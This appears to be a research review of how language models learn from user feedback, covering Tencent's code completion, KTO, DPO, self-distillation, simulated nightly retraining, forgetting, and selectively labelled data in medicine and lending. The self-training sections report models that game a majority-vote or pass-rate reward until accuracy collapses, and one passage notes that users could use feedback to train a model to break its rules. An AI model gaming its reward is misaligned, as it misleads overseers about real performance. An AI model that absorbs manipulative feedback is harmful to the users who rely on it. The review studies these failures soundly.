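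The shorter wait also makes the other results harder to interpret, since people may be more patient with a model that answers quickly. The edits users keep resemble the responses Cursor trains on, so we would expect that measure to improve. None of these measures shows whether programmers finished more work or introduced fewer bugs.

Cursor's later reports put more weight on simulated training. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 and a new way of giving feedback inside a session. It contains no new results from live use. SpaceX has bought Cursor for $60 billion, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*.

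### Learning from accepted and corrected code

Few developers can release a model every two hours. The alternatives below mostly use stored records and differ in what each record must contain.

| Method | What a record must contain | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on accepted outputs | The input and an output the user kept | Makes that output more likely |
| Fine-tuning on corrections | The input and the user's final version | Makes the user's version more likely |
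| KTO | The input, one output and a yes or no | Raises or lowers that output's probability |
| DPO | The input and two outputs, one preferred | Widens the gap between the two |
| Self-distillation | The input, the output and the user's reply | Moves the model towards what it would have written after seeing the reply |

Fine-tuning on accepted outputs is the simplest of these methods. The developer keeps the suggestions that programmers accepted and trains the model to reproduce them token by token. Because this leaves out the rejections, the model gets no direct evidence of what to avoid. The result also depends heavily on which answers the developer keeps. As a check on their own method, Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on recorded chatbot answers without selecting the good ones. Its accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 81.9% to 73.2%. Some of the answers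 came from older, weaker models, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

A user's correction can be a better example than anything the model wrote. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on the code that programmers at Tencent Cloud finally left in their files. Suppose the model suggests `print(error)`, and the programmer instead types `log_event(error)` and several more lines. The system saves the code just before and after the gap she is filling. When she moves to another file or changes that surrounding code, the system records whatever is now in the gap as the completion she wanted.

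The raw text is usually longer than a useful suggestion, so a larger language model cuts it down to the next logical step, in this case `log_event(error)`. Another check removes invalid code, passwords and personal data. The developers then fine-tune the completion model to produce the shortened version from the original context.

The researchers included empty examples for cases where the model should suggest nothing. With 50,000 examples in total, one empty example for every ten others worked best, while a larger share made the model too reluctant to suggest anything. Like Cursor's reward threshold, this ratio affects how readily the model makes suggestions, but it doesn't correspond to a particular chance of acceptance, so the developer has to find the best ratio by trial and error.

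Over five months, the acceptance rate inside Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, while the share of all code written by the model rose only from 35.2% to 38.3%. Among outside users, the acceptance rate was 25.01% with the earlier model and 37.55% with the new one, and the share of code written by the model was 36.05% with the earlier model and 40.58% with the new one. The smaller increase in the model's share of code suggests that part of the rise in acceptance came from fewer or shorter suggestions, as may have happened at Cursor.

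The engineers kept revising their data pipeline during those five months, so the monthly figures can't isolate the effect of the corrections. The researchers don't describe randomly assigning outside users to the two models, but the improvement among those users was large and appeared in every programming language listed. In a separate offline test on Python, with 30,000 to 200,000 examples, scores generally rose with the amount of data.

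The method assumes that the code a programmer leaves in place is right, but Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it may be a temporary workaround. The method also works best where people have to fix a bad output before they can continue. Someone who gets a poor restaurant recommendation from a chatbot just eats somewhere else, so the log doesn't record her better choice.

### Learning from yes/no labels and preferred pairs

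Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) can train a model on a rejected output without a record of what the user wanted instead. Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and named it after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains against losses. Each record needs only an input, an output and a label of good or bad, which an editor can collect when users press Tab to accept a suggestion or Escape to reject it.

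KTO compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training. For an output y to an input x, let

r(x, y) = log [ probability of y now / probability of y in the frozen copy ].

A positive r means training has made the output more likely. KTO raises r for good outputs and lowers it for bad ones, relative to z, the average r for the model's own outputs. It does this by increasing σ(β(r − z)) for a good output and σ(β(z − r)) for a bad one, where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u). The constant β controls how quickly σ levels off as r moves away from z. Because σ is nearly flat at both ends, an output whose r is already far from z in either direction has little further influence on training, which limits the harm from a few wrong labels.

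The developer can weight good and bad examples differently when one kind is much rarer. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or exceeded methods based on pairs for models with between 1 and 30 billion parameters. But much of their data came from splitting existing preference pairs into single labelled answers, and those labels are more reliable than clicks. If an editor records every pause as a rejection, KTO will treat the false rejections the same way as real ones.

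Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, learns from two outputs for the same input when it is known which one is better. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

−log σ( β[ r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) ] ).

At the start, r is 0 for both outputs, so σ is 0.5. With β = 1, if training doubles the probability of the preferred output and halves that of the rejected one, the difference in r becomes log 4 and σ rises to 0.8. The developer doesn't need a separate reward model or new outputs during training. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as standard reinforcement learning from human preferences at summarising text and writing single replies in a dialogue.

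DPO depends only on how likely the preferred output is relative to the rejected one, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster. The larger obstacle in live use is that people rarely see two answers, so somebody has to construct the pairs. If a user changes `print(error)` to `log_event(error)`, that correction supplies a pair, with the user's version preferred and the original rejected. Developers can also construct pairs without any users. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes a code-completion model trained with DPO on artificial pairs made from reference code.

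A developer can also train a separate model to predict each kind of user reaction and use its predictions as rewards. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes models that estimate how likely users of a public chatbot are to react in ways such as adding an emoji or requesting a new answer. The chatbot's developers experimented with using these predictions in training, but they say that how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning is an open research question.

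### Learning from the user's reply

Reducing a user's written reply to a good-or-bad rating loses most of the information in it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether water is wet and requests only a yes or no. It writes, "YES, water is wet," and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The user is objecting only to the words after "YES", but a low reward for the whole answer would make the "YES" less likely too.

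Kleine Buening and colleagues use the reply to score each token separately. They first record the probability that the model gave to each token when it had seen only the question. Then they put the user's reply into the input as well, and measure the probability that the same model now gives to the same tokens. The score of a token is

A = log [ probability with the reply / probability without it ].

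If the token "water" had a probability of 0.6 without the reply and 0.15 with it, its score would be log(0.15/0.6), or about −1.39. "YES" might keep its probability and score close to 0. The researchers then replace R with A in the policy gradient, so the update makes the unwanted words less likely and has little effect on the rest. They call this self-distillation. Distillation trains one model to imitate another's probabilities, and here the model learns to imitate itself with the reply in its input.

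This can also handle replies that don't evaluate the model's answer. When a user asked for an email and then for 27 × 4, the scores on the email were close to 0, so that exchange would hardly have changed the model. When the user instead asked for a more formal email, words like "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative scores. A change of subject occasionally produced slightly positive scores, so a user who gave up and moved on may still count as mildly satisfied.

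The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations, chosen because they contained feedback. The largest, with 8 billion weights, improved on all five tests they report. Its accuracy at following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and its win rate in a comparison of general answers rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. When trained on an unselected sample of conversations, it still improved on these two tests but got slightly worse at difficult mathematics and coding questions. A model half its size gained 8.2 points in the comparison of general answers and lost 1.2 on the difficult questions.

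These gains are modest, and they came from recorded answers written by other companies' models. On fresh data from simulated users, the method adapted much faster. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a model beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons. When the researchers reversed the preference, the model quickly adapted again. This speed could be dangerous with real users, because the method can't distinguish a legitimate request from an attempt to train the model to break its rules.

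Cursor uses a related technique in Composer 2.5, but with hints instead of users' replies. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, the training system inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point, then moves the model's probabilities without the reminder towards its probabilities with it. One such error would barely affect a single reward given at the end of a session with hundreds of steps.

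*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* also uses a form of self-distillation, storing lessons as notes before training them into the weights. Dong and colleagues tested whether the notes had to come from the model's own experience. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, a small model won 7.3% of the time without notes, 22.7% after training on notes that a larger model had written from its own games, and 31.1% after training on notes from the small model's games. The larger model's advice may have relied on strategies that the smaller one couldn't carry out.

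Extracting lessons from the games also mattered. In a box-pushing puzzle, a model that won 7.5% of the time improved to only 7.8% after training with raw records of past games, but to 21.4% with lessons drawn from games. The approach needs no rewards, and the developer doesn't need access to the user's computer during training. But both games were small, with a three-by-three grid for the lake and one box in the puzzle. They also gave accurate feedback after every move, which customers don't do.

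### A comparison on the same records

Li and colleagues compared several of these methods and one of their own. Their method splits each user message into parts and checks, for each part, whether every fully correct answer to the original request would have to satisfy it. If so, the model learns that part as default behaviour through self-distillation. The method uses optional requests, such as the one for a kitchen analogy, to train a second component that reviews each finished answer and either leaves it unchanged or calls for a specific revision.

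The table shows the average scores of two models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, on new tasks after training on simulated feedback. Higher scores are better, and repeated runs typically differed by 0.2 to 0.4 points.

| Training method | 8-billion model | 14-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.17 | 49.81 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 48.63 | 49.26 |
| DPO | 47.81 | 48.41 |
| Self-distillation from the whole reply | 49.56 | 48.69 |
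| Li and colleagues' method | 55.85 | 53.22 |

Fine-tuning and DPO made both models slightly worse. The logs contained no preferred answers, so the researchers had to construct them, which weakens the result as evidence against the two methods. A product that records users' own corrections, as Tencent's does, would start with better examples. The comparison also left out KTO.

The advantage of sorting the feedback was smaller with real users. After training on real conversations, the 14-billion-parameter model gained 3.8 points on a test of following instructions and 2.5 in a comparison of general answers, but only about 1 point on new requests from the same collection of conversations. One likely reason is that the real feedback was of lower quality. Li and colleagues had a language model check whether the first reaction to each task was relevant, specific, and clear about what was wrong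 and what to change. The feedback met all these conditions for 97.0% of tasks in the simulated data and 50.4% in the real conversations.

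## What happens when a model keeps learning for weeks

Most of the gains described so far came from one or a few rounds of training. A product that learns from live use would repeat such rounds for months, and each update would train on work that earlier updates had influenced. Kongsilp simulated this with small models in 127 runs, most two weeks long and the longest a year.

### How the nightly training worked

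The learner was Qwen3, an openly available language model from Alibaba. Six runs used a version with 1.7 billion weights, and the rest used one with 0.6 billion. Each run followed the overnight routine described earlier, with thirty tasks a day and fine-tuning of an adapter at night. Each attempt the judge accepted became a lesson, an example for the model to imitate. The system also replayed the 150 most recent training examples each night, so the model saw lessons from earlier days again. On most mornings, an exam tested the updated model on tasks it never practised.

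In 115 of the runs, the tasks came from WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model reads a request, searches among 1,000 products and clicks through pages until it buys something or has taken fifteen steps. The shop's software scores the purchase from 0 to 1 by how well its type, features, options and price match the request. The exam score is the average of these scores over fifty requests, multiplied by 100.

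The runs differed mainly in the judge.

| Judge | What it bases its decision on |
|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score, with 0.5 or more counting as good |
| Stated verdict | The kind of reaction the simulated user chose to give, such as praise or a complaint, read without error |
| The model alone | Its own steps and what it bought |
| The model with the user's words | The same, plus the user's reaction |
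| Separate reader | The request and the user's reaction, but not what the model did |

The true outcome serves only as an upper limit, because a real product rarely has it for every task. The separate reader is another 0.6-billion-weight model, trained beforehand on reactions from other conversations. Its weights stay fixed during a run, so the nightly training can't change how it judges reactions.

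The model also got a second try at a rejected purchase, with the user's comment as a hint, except when the true outcome was the judge. If the judge accepted the second try, the system trained the model on it too and used DPO to favour it over the first. The runs therefore differed in more than the judge, and Kongsilp didn't measure how much the second tries mattered.

### The shopping results

The model scored about 13 before any training. When its answers were graded against the true outcome, it reached 62 within a week and stayed there. In the one run of this kind that lasted a year, the score never fell below 55 after the second week. Nightly training therefore doesn't have to make a model worse, at least on this task.

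When the model judged its own work, it improved almost as fast and then lost most of the gain. On day 7, the runs averaged 55 without the user's words and 45 with them. By day 14, all nine runs had fallen below their day-7 scores. Kongsilp continued a separate set of five such runs for a year. Their average score peaked at 52 around day 6 and never recovered, ending at 5 with three of the five runs at 0.

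| Judge | Simulated user | Average on day 14 | Later average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | Plain | 14 | Not tested |
| True outcome | Plain | 63 | 61 after a year (one run) |
| The model alone | Plain | 27 | Not tested |
| The model with the user's words | Plain | 23 | 5 after a year (separate runs) |
| Stated verdict | Plain | 42 | Not tested |
| Lenient reader | Realistic | 23 | Not tested |
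| Strict reader | Realistic | 45 | 15 on day 60 |

The plain user responds to each outcome with one fixed kind of sentence and stays silent a fifth of the time. The realistic user may also give up politely, answer vaguely or move on to the next request. Switching from the plain user to the realistic one made no difference to runs judged by the true outcome, which still scored about 62.

Results varied widely between the five runs that used the lenient reader, the version that wrongly counted a polite give-up as a success. Two runs reached 55 and 57, close to the best possible. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night, when each trained on one to three attempts in which the model bought nothing and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying. These three runs never recovered. Almost every attempt they trained on afterwards was also a failure, because a model that never completes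 a purchase produces no successes to learn from.

The strict reader abstains unless a reaction is a clear verdict on the result. On day 14, four of its five runs were between 53 and 60, while the fifth had dropped to 0 after learning from a single give-up on the first night. Kongsilp then extended all five runs to sixty days, and the four good ones slowly declined to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60. Only 2% to 10% of their lessons were failures. But they got only about two lessons a day, compared with twenty or more with the true outcome, because the reader accepted only about one in eight of the model's good attempts.

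The cause of this fade is unknown. The small number of lessons doesn't explain it well on its own, since some runs with even fewer lessons kept their gains for two weeks. Repetition might contribute. The replayed examples cover about 40 to 50 lessons, so at two lessons a day the model would train on the same lesson for about three weeks, compared with about two nights at twenty a day. As a next step, Kongsilp proposes a run that uses the true outcome but accepts only two lessons a day, which would help to separate these explanations.

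### What the shopping runs can support

Nearly all the improvement came from the model learning to complete its orders. At first, it bought something in only 19% of exam tasks, usually because it ran out of steps. After two weeks of training scored on the true outcome, it bought something in 99%. The purchases were no better, averaging 67 before training and 63 after. Multiplying the purchase rate by the average score gives an exam score of about 13 before training (0.19 × 67) and 62 after (0.99 × 63). A few examples can teach or undo such a simple skill. Subtler skills, such as writing correct code, might respond quite differently.

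Among the 97 two-week runs that learned anything, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orderings. Without the runs judged by the true outcome, it was −0.61. The correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures, which raises the share of failures among its lessons.

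The first night is a cleaner test because all runs start from about the same level. Twenty runs had a separate reader, including five with an early version. Seven of the twenty learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Of the other thirteen, only one finished below 28, and it had never learned anything. This is good evidence that early mistakes are dangerous when lessons are few. But the shoppers are simulated, and Kongsilp wrote the rules for how often they give up, complain or say thanks. A company with less polite customers might see fewer collapses.

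### When the customer can't see the result

The other twelve runs used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the model talks with a simulated customer and changes bookings or orders in a database. An attempt succeeds only if the database ends in the right state. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the customer, who could see the conversation but not the database. For thirty days, the model practised on airline and retail tasks. It was tested regularly on those and on telecom tasks, which it never practised. Its lessons were selected using either the true outcome or the strict reader.

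Only 20% of the conversations the reader accepted had succeeded. Most of these customers sincerely thanked the model for work it hadn't done, as the airline customer with the uncancelled booking did. The table shows the average share of exam tasks the larger model completed on the first and last day.

| Tasks | True outcome as judge | Strict reader as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Airline (practised) | 28% → 35% | 25% → 2% |
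| Retail (practised) | 11% → 6% | 11% → 3% |
| Telecom (not practised) | 32% → 10% | 33% → 8% |
| All exam tasks | 23% → 13% | 23% → 4% |

The damage from false lessons is clearest in the airline scores, where the model improved slightly with one judge and almost completely failed with the other. Interpreting customers' reactions more accurately would not have fixed this, because their words contained no information about the database. Kongsilp suggests learning instead from later consequences, such as a returned item or a cancelled booking.

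In the runs judged by the true outcome, the overall score fell even though every lesson was correct. About three quarters of the lessons came from airline tasks, where the small models succeed more often, although there were more than twice as many retail tasks to practise on. Telecom scores fell in all six of these runs, including the three with the smaller model. With the larger model, they fell about as far whichever judge chose the lessons. Training on a narrow mix of successes may therefore have damaged an ability that the lessons never exercised.

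Kongsilp ran each combination of model and judge only three times, and one airline task is worth five points, so changes of less than about ten points, including the rise in airline scores and the fall in retail scores, could be noise. Kongsilp also didn't include a version without training in this test, so each run can be compared only with its own starting score.

### Self-judgement in larger models

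Larger models can decline in the same way when they grade themselves. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on maths problems without using the correct answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and a solution earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the most common one. When the model trained on about 17,000 problems, its accuracy on separate tests at first rose about as fast as in training with the true answers. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed just as the reward jumped. By then the model was giving nearly the same final answer to every problem, which guaranteed that its solutions would agree. A model trained with the true answers kept improving.

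The mathematics of this reward explains why early success can turn into decline. Let p be the probability that the model gives its most common answer. In the analysis by He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, a full update would raise it to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / ( p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p ),

where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its previous version. With β = 1, a probability of 0.4 would become 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. A real training step goes only part of the way, but in the same direction. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so training strengthens right and wrong answers alike. When He and colleagues trained a model on each of 25 problems separately, using its own confidence as the reward, its usual answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong in only three cases.

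They also compared five rewards of this kind and adjusted the training settings for each. Nearly all settings eventually led to decline, and the most stable ones delayed it to about 1,000 steps. Models trained on 128 problems or fewer were an exception and stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) also found that collapse grows with the size of the training set, and attributes it to how training on one problem affects the answers to others.

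Kongsilp's models judged each attempt as good or bad instead of taking a vote, so the mechanism there may be different, but a similar remedy could still work. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a small set of problems with known answers can show when to stop training, which preserves the best version of the model.

Even a correct judge doesn't always prevent a collapse. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion weights on programming tasks, rewarding code that passed an automatic check. In one run, the larger model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% in fifty steps, then fell to near zero by step 200. Both models' success rates also rose and fell in shorter runs, and penalties on changing the model didn't prevent the fall. A method that compares several attempts at the same task improved the final results, but the 7-billion-weight model still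 lost about 17 points between the peak and the end of each short run. Lin's explanation is that continued training narrows the model to a few brittle ways of earning the reward.

### Why networks forget

The loss of telecom skill looks like catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses existing abilities as it trains on something new. The same weights contribute to many abilities, but training adjusts them to improve the outputs in the current batch without measuring the effect on other outputs. For example, if the maker of a code editor trained its model for a month on accepted Python suggestions, the model could get worse at database queries while Python programmers accepted a larger share of its suggestions.

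A model can forget even when the set of tasks stays the same. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, collected a model's successful attempts during reinforcement learning on logic, maths or coding problems. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on these attempts, either in the original order or shuffled. The data was the same, but in all six settings the original order caused more forgetting, measured as the gap between a model's best and final success rates on each problem. As a model changes, so do the problems it can learn from and the answers it gives, and each batch shifts it towards its most recent behaviour. A product that trains on each day's records as they arrive has the same problem, and it can't mix in records from later days.

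### Replaying old examples

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data so that training penalizes damage to old abilities. Shen and colleagues added earlier successes to ongoing reinforcement learning and reduced forgetting in seven of eight settings. Their largest model, with 8 billion weights, finished training with 41.3% of its maths answers correct, compared with 34.4% without replay. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), one model of about 7 billion weights lost an average of 13.93 points on earlier tasks while it learned a series of new ones without replay. Replaying a tenth as much data, drawn from the model's own earlier answers, cut the loss to 0.65 points, and replaying a hundredth as much cut it to 2.29.

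Text generated by the model itself can replace real old examples. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had a model with 1 billion weights generate ordinary text, given only a marker for the start of a document. They then taught it a language for designing computer chips, while penalising any change in its predictions on the generated text. Its general knowledge scores hardly fell. This method would help a company that has deleted its users' old records or never had permission to keep them.

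Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, object that replay makes a model rehearse an ever larger collection as it gains experience. *MSSR* (2026) still describes replay as particularly practical for large language models, because it changes only the data and works with most training methods.

Kongsilp's system already used replay, but only of recent lessons. Those came mostly from airline tasks and never from telecom, so they gave the model little or no practice in the abilities it was losing. Nobody has yet tested whether a balanced selection would have prevented the losses.

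### Training fewer weights

Another approach is to leave most of the model unchanged. The adapter in Kongsilp's runs is a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It stores the change to a large table of weights as the product of two much thinner tables, so there are far fewer numbers to train. Evidence on whether this prevents forgetting is mixed. In the shopping runs, four LoRA designs, including some that froze old adapters and added new ones, all declined when the model judged itself. Marek and colleagues found that a LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and also forgot more. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that robot models did avoid serious forgetting, but only when a LoRA was combined with a large pretrained model and training on the model's own current actions.

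Even a small LoRA affects every output. Lin and colleagues tried to make the changes more local by giving a model with 1.3 billion weights a memory layer of a million slots. Each word uses only a small number of these slots. For each new fact, training changed only 500 slots, chosen because the fact used them much more than general text does. After the model had learned 1,000 facts, its score on a set of other questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% for a LoRA and 89% for fine-tuning all the weights.

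In that experiment, the method learned the new facts at least as well as the others. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test on a smaller model. The method again caused little forgetting, but it raised the score on a medical exam by only 2.5 points, less than the other methods did. The low forgetting may therefore come partly from learning less.

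### Penalising change

Developers can also add a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy. Its effect depends on which inputs they use to measure the change. In reinforcement learning, developers usually measure it only on the new task, where they may want the model to change. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained image-and-text models on five tasks in turn. The usual penalty made the models learn new tasks less well and didn't reliably improve their final scores.

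A penalty on the weights themselves worked better. After each task, the method marks the weights that changed most and discourages later training from changing them again. A model with 4 billion weights finished with an average accuracy of 67.3% over the five tasks, against 55.9% for the best alternative. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%, so the gain depended on which weights were protected.

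Penalties also work well with replay, because the developer can then measure change on old material. Marek and colleagues did this with generated text. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that the combination greatly reduced forgetting without making the new training less effective, even with a LoRA.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

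The studies disagree most about reinforcement learning, the method Cursor uses. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared it with training models to imitate supplied answers, using language models with 3 billion weights and a robot model with 7 billion. When both methods performed similarly on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old skills much better. The researchers attribute this to on-policy data, meaning the model's own current outputs. Training on these makes some of its existing answers more likely, whereas supplied answers can pull it towards ones it would never have written. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reached the same conclusion across several tasks and model families.

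Luo and colleagues reply that such tests used old or narrow tasks, which may have appeared in the models' pre-training data. On newer and more varied tasks, they found serious forgetting with reinforcement learning too. The type of model probably explains part of the disagreement. *CFA* (2026) found much less forgetting in four text-only models than in models that also process images, and one of the text-only models refused exactly as many harmful requests after training as before. But Shen and colleagues' text-only models still lost the ability to solve some problems in the subject they were being trained on. Most of the other experiments looked for damage to unrelated skills, and a company that checks only for that could miss losses within the subject being trained.

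Replay has the most consistent support of these remedies, although the experiments used prepared tasks with models of at most about 8 billion weights, not months of feedback from real users. Larger models may forget less. Marek and colleagues found that a model with spare capacity could learn new material while keeping the old, but a small model that had already trained on a vast amount of text had to overwrite some of the old material. Developers often train models small enough to run on a phone this heavily, so Kongsilp's results may overstate how much a large model would forget.

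## Why systems with a narrow use may get too little feedback

In Kongsilp's shopping simulation, models that got about two lessons a day slowly lost what they had learned, for reasons that are still unclear. Many real products would have to learn from similarly little feedback. A program that reads one kind of scan for one hospital may handle only a few dozen cases a day. Doctors may never find out whether some of its answers were right, and the hospital may not let the developer use the records.

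### A tool that reads 40 scans a day

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in brain scans. The tool reads 40 scans a day and gets 2% of them wrong, or about 292 of the 14,600 it reads each year. The developer needs these errors most, because the model has little to learn from scans it already reads correctly. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained their small models on 14,000 conversations, and the scan tool would take 48 years to make that many errors.

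The developer would also struggle to show that a new version is better. Suppose it hopes that retraining has cut the error rate from 2% to 1.5%, and gives half of the scans to each version to find out. Researchers usually ask for 5% significance and 80% power. The comparison should then report a difference only 5% of the time if the versions are equally good, and should detect a real fall of this size 80% of the time. Each version must read about

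n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

scans, where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For 0.02 and 0.015, n is about 10,800. The two versions together need about 21,600 scans, which takes this hospital some 540 days. At 400 million requests a day, Cursor's Tab model handles as many in about five seconds.

A larger improvement is much easier to detect. Showing that the error rate had fallen from 2% to 1% would take only about 2,300 scans per version, or 116 days in all. But as the tool gets better, each further gain becomes harder to detect. Showing that the rate had fallen by a further quarter, from 1% to 0.75%, would take about 21,800 scans per version.

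Running both versions on the same scans saves time, because only the scans that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If the new version corrected a quarter of the old errors and made no new ones, the developer would need about 1,600 scans, or 40 days' work. If it corrected half of the old errors but made new ones on 0.5% of scans, its error rate would be the same, 1.5%, but the developer would need about 4,700 scans. All these figures assume that somebody establishes the right answer for every scan, which is unlikely in a busy hospital.

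### When people check only what the system flags

Suppose half of the tool's errors are missed bleeds and half are false alarms, and doctors recheck only the scans it flags. Each year they find about 146 false alarms, while about 146 missed bleeds are recorded as healthy scans. Because the doctors correct only false alarms, a model trained on these records will learn to flag fewer scans and may miss more bleeds.

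A bank has the same problem if its investigators examine only the payments that its fraud software flags. They hear about other fraud only when a customer complains. Spam filters, by contrast, get little feedback on the messages they do flag. People can report junk that reaches their inbox, but few search the spam folder for legitimate mail.

Computer scientists call this the apple tasting problem. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) credits the idea to a 2000 paper by Helmbold, Littlestone and Long. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes a learner that looks at apples one by one and decides from their appearance which to taste. Tasting reveals whether an apple is bad, but a tasted apple can't be sold. In the formal version in *Apple Tasting* (2023), the learner predicts 0 or 1 for each case and sees the correct answer only after predicting 1, so it never finds out when it has wrongly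 predicted 0.

A bank can investigate a payment after letting it through, but in some other cases there is no outcome to find. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) points out that a lender sees whether someone repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer sees how well someone works only after hiring them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a defendant stays in jail until trial, nobody can know whether he would have turned up in court. Researchers call such records selectively labelled, because an earlier decision determined which cases have an outcome.

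*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a small example to show how badly retraining on such records can go wrong. A lender has a large group of applicants, with 90% of the people, and a small group, with 10%, and all of them would repay. The lender's model has a single weight θ, which can't be negative. It gives people in the small group a repayment probability of 1/(1 + e^−θ) and people in the large group 1/(1 + e^θ), and the lender approves anyone with at least 50%.

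If the lender had outcomes for everybody, training would set θ to 0 and give both groups a 50% chance of repaying, which is the best this crude model can do. But if θ starts even slightly above 0, the lender approves only the small group. Everyone in that group repays, so retraining pushes θ as high as it can go. If the maximum is 3, the model gives the small group a 95% chance of repaying and the large group 5%. The lender no longer lends to the large group, so it will never get a record that contradicts these estimates.

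The example is a constructed worst case, and a model that could learn that everyone repays would not fail in this way. But it shows that retraining on accepted cases can fail even when people don't change their behaviour in response to the model.

### When the outcome comes late or the alert changes it

Some outcomes take a long time to observe. In the United States, the score that helps decide who gets a donated lung includes a prediction of whether the patient will survive for a year after the transplant. Nobody can check that prediction in less than a year. The score was introduced in 2005 and had changed only twice by 2015.

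Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, used old records to estimate the effect of updating a model every three months. Each quarter had about 456 transplants and 60 deaths. The researchers updated the model on one quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's. In real use, the outcomes needed for that update would have arrived about a year later, long after the next quarter's operations. The results therefore show how much a model can learn from one quarter's records, but not how well it would perform with the delay.

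An alert can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose software warns that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor gives her antibiotics at once, and she recovers without meeting the definition of sepsis. Her record shows an alert and no sepsis, as it would after a false alarm. If the developer trains the model on that record, the model learns that patients like her are not at risk.

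*The early warning paradox* (Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model trained on such records may learn to find the patients who will get worse whatever doctors do, instead of those whom prompt treatment would save. To illustrate this, the paper compares how well haemoglobin and age predicted death within 24 hours among patients at King's College Hospital in London. Haemoglobin did no better than chance, while age was a far stronger predictor. Yet low haemoglobin can be a sign of bleeding, which doctors can treat, whereas they can do nothing about a patient's age. The comparison is deliberately simple, and it can't show how much of haemoglobin's poor result is due to successful treatment.

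Counting every apparent false alarm as a life saved would be just as wrong. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that only 14.5% of the patients flagged by a widely used sepsis model developed sepsis. The model gave about 24 false alerts for every true one when each prediction was counted separately. Treatment may have protected some of the flagged patients who didn't develop sepsis, but sepsis is rare enough that most of them were probably never going to develop it.

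Ellis and colleagues also describe two randomised trials of alerts for sudden kidney injury. In both, the alerts changed what doctors did, but patients' outcomes did not improve. In one trial, 15.6% of patients at non-teaching hospitals died with the alerts, compared with 8.6% without. A good outcome after an alert is therefore weak evidence that the alert helped.

### Retraining on records the model has shaped

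*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem with updating a risk score that doctors already act on. The old score influences treatment, which influences the outcome, so a new score fitted to those outcomes gives the wrong risks. Scotland's health service has met this problem with SPARRA, its score for predicting emergency admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that family doctors could already see version 3, and might act on it, while researchers were developing version 4.

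Early studies simulated the effect of repeated retraining. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) looked at wrong predictions that come true because doctors act on them. In its example, an intensive care model wrongly predicts that a patient will die. Doctors stop trying to cure him and give only palliative care, and he dies earlier than he might have, so his record makes the prediction look correct.

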